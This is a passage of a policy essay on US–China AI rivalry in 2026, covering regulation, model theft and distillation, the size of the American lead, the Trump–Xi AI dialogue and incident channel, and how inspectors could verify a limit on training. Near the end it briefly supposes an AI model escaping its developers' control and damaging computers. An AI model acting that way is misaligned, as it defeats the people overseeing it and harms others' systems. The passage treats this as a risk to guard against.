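China has relaxed some rules with competition in mind. Abiri notes that the final version of its 2023 measures dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement. Since then, the two countries' approaches to regulation have become more similar. Washington took Anthropic's Claude Fable offline in 2026, which ChinaTalk's host called the first real global impact of regulation on a model provider. Beijing is planning much more regulation, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting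 America's Version of It*. An American testing requirement would therefore not leave American companies competing with an unregulated Chinese industry.

### A lead that leaks

On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese AI developers of aggressively and maliciously distilling advanced American models. China has begun to argue that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trading practice. Webster accepts that distillation happens but says Chinese models are "not excellent only because of distillation".

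How much distillation contributes matters for any plan to use a lead for safety work. Suppose an American company finishes a powerful model and studies it for four months before release. If the model stays secret, the company has used up four months of its lead and learned something. If Chinese spies copy the model in the first week, China can use it at once, and the lead is gone.

Better security makes models harder to steal, whereas moving faster only gives thieves a better model to take. Security rules are restrictions too. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and that chips that reveal their location would be harder to smuggle. Such rules take companies some time and money to follow, but they could easily lengthen the American lead overall.

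If Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead under tighter controls is even roughly right, the controls could lengthen the United States' lead substantially. Extending it from 28 weeks to 52 would gain 24 weeks, four times the delay from the six-week test.

Measures against distillation can't be as effective as measures against theft. A company that sells access to its model has to show customers the model's answers, and it can't always tell which customers are collecting them to train a rival model. It could keep its best model for internal use, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

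### How far ahead is far enough?

In a December 2026 essay, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, doubts that Americans will ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. She starts from Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Several people in Washington told her that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable slowing down. When she asked them how far ahead was far enough, nobody gave a clear answer.

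Qian argues that this isn't really a question about models. Evaluators keep finding that Chinese models are months behind, but people who are afraid of China then point to something else that it is good at. She goes through six of these supposed advantages, which she calls the "but China" bundle, and says that many of the claims about them mistake China's ambitions for achievements:

- **Talent.** China has many engineers, and some well-known researchers have gone home from the United States. But of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power for experiments.
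- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity is no use to an AI company without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks.
- **Data.** People assume that China's surveillance gives its companies more material for training. But only about 1.1% of the web is in Chinese, and companies such as the owner of WeChat don't share their data with competitors. Developers also rely less on raw text than they used to. By one estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic used about 5% of their computing power in early 2024 for post-training, in which a model learns from specialised examples and practice tasks, and would use 55% by late 2026.

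The other three are China's success at selling AI products, the popularity of its open-weight models and how quickly its industries adopt AI. Qian thinks none of the three she discusses in most detail would matter much during a slowdown, because they wouldn't let China turn a few extra months into a more capable model.

Her points about chips and post-training are convincing. Her comparison of electricity per person is less so, because a data centre needs a strong grid connection regardless of how many people share the grid. Her talent figures mostly concern people who left China years ago, and 80,000 Hours says that more and more of the top researchers who studied in China stay there to work. Someone who sees the race as a contest over factories and drones can reasonably care about how fast China adopts AI, even if the speed of adoption doesn't indicate who will build the best model.

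Her claims about Washington are based on a few conversations, but members of Trump's cabinet have said similar things in public. A June 2026 Brookings podcast played a recording of Scott Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially" and that the United States had to keep its lead. In another, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the country could not lose the "AI arms race". Neither said how large a lead would be enough.

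A government could reasonably want a bigger lead, because nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe, and measurements of the lead could be wrong by several months. But it can allow for this uncertainty without asking for an unlimited margin. It could assume that the lead is four months, the lowest recent estimate, keep two in reserve and let companies spend the other two on safety. If it won't say how big a lead would be enough, a larger one won't make it more willing to slow down, because it can always say that the lead is still too small.

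## Whether race talk prevents an agreement

A government that never feels far enough ahead to slow down alone might still agree to slow down with its rival. Critics of the race narrative fear that it makes such an agreement harder too, because a leader who has told voters that their country must win can't easily accept shared limits. If the narrative locks states into racing, we would expect American and Chinese diplomacy on AI to have failed in 2026, when Trump kept saying that whoever wins AI wins.

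### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, they founded joint boards on trade and investment, according to The Korea Times. Shortly before that summit, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks about AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge, as Transformer noted. Roytburg reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that the first AI dialogue took place in September, just before Xi came to Washington.

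In public, Trump ruled out new limits. Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) quotes his post before the talks on 24 September, in which he said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", claimed that China did too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). At the White House that day, Xi listed AI first among the subjects to discuss and asked that it always stay under human control. But Bessent had already proposed that each country notify the other of problems, and by the end of the visit the two sides had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

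On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the two governments to use the dialogue to swap methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

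The American and Chinese accounts of these meetings differ. For September, the table compares the White House's fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times, with *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. For November, it compares what Trump and Bessent told the press with Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

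| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Military use (November) | No major operation without a human involved | Not mentioned; AI in general must stay under human control |
| Joint guardrails (November) | Agreed, according to Trump | Not mentioned |

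The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's September list uses only "AI". Bessent had called the talks the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" a few days before the White House published its own name for them. In Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report in November, Trump asked for more cooperation on 超级智能, "super intelligence", while Xi spoke of 人工智能, the ordinary term for AI. The difference is harmless in a general dialogue but could matter a great deal in a treaty, because a limit on "super intelligence" in Trump's sense would apply to nearly all software that makes predictions.

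The gap over military AI is more serious. Bessent called the understanding on human control one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did publish a declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", so they could put a shared principle in writing when they wanted to.

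Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article about the deal, asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at the start. It also notes that in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That understanding was much narrower than the deal, but its scope was clearer.

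The incident channel is just as vague. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to report. For example, it isn't clear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face, or only about an attack on a Chinese company. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times before the summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on those details and on how much each government cared about it.

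### What the talks cost

Diplomacy didn't fail while talk of a race was prominent, so the strongest form of the critics' prediction is wrong. According to Chen, China's foreign ministry said on 14 September that "vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. The Chinese government agreed to the dialogue less than two weeks later.

But nothing the two governments have agreed to would slow either one. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Even a state determined to reach superintelligence first would have good reason to accept an incident channel, since it uses no computing power and might prevent an accidental war. The events of 2026 therefore show that two countries can talk while they compete, but are a poor test of whether those countries could agree to limit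 what they build.

The record on limits fits the critics' view better. In September Trump said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He might have refused them anyway, since he often objects to regulation that has nothing to do with China, but this was the reason he thought would persuade people. Even when he announced joint guardrails in November, he said that America was first, China was second and "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the newspaper that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, the guardrails will probably not include anything that narrows the American lead.

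The talks may also result more from a general improvement in US-China relations than from a change of mind about AI. AI comes seventh of eight items in Xinhua's September list. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that Xi wants calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. This would help explain why Beijing reacted mildly to the American chip rules of 16 November. Its commerce ministry said the rules broke the leaders' understandings, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for products from chips to military equipment. The two presidents plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

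The trade truce has protected the AI dialogue so far. If the truce ended, the dialogue might well end too, no matter how worried both governments were about AI.

### The price of arguing for cooperation

Even if race talk doesn't stop presidents from meeting, it can weaken the people who would have to prepare a more ambitious agreement. In Shanghai in 2025, Samm Sacks heard an anonymous complaint that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan had undercut Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. If a Chinese official proposes that companies test their models for longer, a colleague could now ask why China should wait while America tries to dominate it.

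Later events suggest that the damage was limited. Chinese regulators have since strengthened their warnings and rules on AI safety, so advocates of such rules evidently kept some influence. Without the plan's first line, they might have had more influence, or found it easier to defend cooperation with Americans as well as domestic rules, but nobody outside the Chinese government can tell.

The attacks on Senator Sanders for appearing with two Chinese scientists shortly before the May summit are better documented. Doug Kelly said Sanders was falling for Chinese propaganda, and Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials".

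Sanders could safely ignore this, but a young researcher who hopes for a government job or a security clearance might decide that a panel with Chinese scientists isn't worth the trouble. That would be a loss, since such people would have to work out the technical details of any treaty. The effect is plausible but unproven. To measure it, someone would have to find researchers or officials who had turned down contact with Chinese colleagues and ask them why.

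Bessent's behaviour suggests that officials have more freedom than their critics to work with China. He answered Sanders by insisting that America set the global standard, but a few months later was arranging to exchange safety-testing methods with China. He could do both because nobody was likely to accuse Trump's treasury secretary of being soft on China.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". This may be the more common harm. Officials have limited time, and a meeting about who is ahead can replace one about what an incident report should contain.

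### Fear as a reason to talk

Fear of a rival can also bring two countries together, if they are more afraid of what might happen to both. Fear of an AI nobody can control gives a government a reason to want limits that work, even if they don't favour its own side. But a government that mainly fears losing will welcome limits that hold its rival back more than itself, and the rival will notice. Beijing's hostile response to Dario Amodei's essay on pacing is an example.

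Trump's change of tone between September and November looks like the second kind of fear. He kept talking about winning between the two summits, but the dangers of AI became harder to dismiss. KJZZ reports that his announcement came amid growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. In China, Qiushi had warned of an intelligence explosion three days before the summit. This is suggestive, but Trump also had domestic reasons to sound more careful. His party had just lost both houses of Congress, and voters in both parties had shown that they opposed building data centres without limits.

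Some of the people who promoted the race have changed their tone too. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving". According to VOA, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Wang had told Trump in a January 2025 advertisement that America must win the AI war. He doesn't seem to have called for a deal with China, but officials who trusted his warnings about Beijing may find his warning about AI harder to ignore than a similar one from a lifelong critic of the industry.

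During the Cold War, the United States shared a safety measure with its rival in the middle of an arms race. In the 1960s, while both countries were building missiles quickly, it let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links, its locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Americans didn't need trust or inspectors, because they lost very little if the Soviet Union didn't fit similar locks. They would benefit if it did, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would probably have been aimed at them or their allies.

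Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods follows the same logic. A Chinese model that escapes its developers' control could damage American computers, so the United States benefits if Chinese companies test their models well. But tests are harder to share safely than locks, because someone could also use a thorough test of whether a model can break into a power grid to learn how to make it do so.

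The precedent doesn't show that fear will produce limits on AI itself. Better locks on their missiles didn't lead either superpower to build fewer of them. When the superpowers later limited missiles, they had to count them, and a limit on frontier training would require something similar.

### What inspectors would have to check

If the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model on more than 50,000 advanced chips for 90 days, inspectors would first need to know where the chips were. The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to the Straits Times article on Xi. The new American rules are meant to reduce both shares. Without them, inspectors who counted only the legally acquired chips inside China would miss almost two-fifths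 of China's advanced computing power.

A developer could also get the same amount of computation from 25,000 chips running for 180 days. The limit would therefore have to apply to total computation, and inspectors would have to monitor each large data centre continuously. They would also need to tell whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Satellites can show the building and its power supply, but not what the chips are doing. Inspectors would need records from the chips or the software, which could reveal the methods that each country accuses or suspects the other of trying to steal.

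Even a perfect count of computation would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same number of chips. A limit that prevented a dangerous model in 2026 might allow one in 2028. The two governments could also test finished models, but Rendall and colleagues warn that such tests are often wrong. A company might also hide its best model and offer inspectors a weaker one.

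The military pledge would be harder still to check. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An inspector could watch an officer approve a target without knowing whether the officer had considered the decision or just accepted the machine's advice. After the inspector left, a software update could remove the requirement for approval. Armies have a reason to remove that requirement, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents.

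For a deal on training to work, inspectors only need to catch any large violation before it gives the cheater a decisive lead. If AI keeps improving at roughly its present pace, discovering a secret training run after three months would probably leave the other country time to respond. In an intelligence explosion, three months could be far too late. A deal would therefore be easiest to enforce if governments made it before AI could improve itself without human help, but that is also when they may be least convinced they need one.
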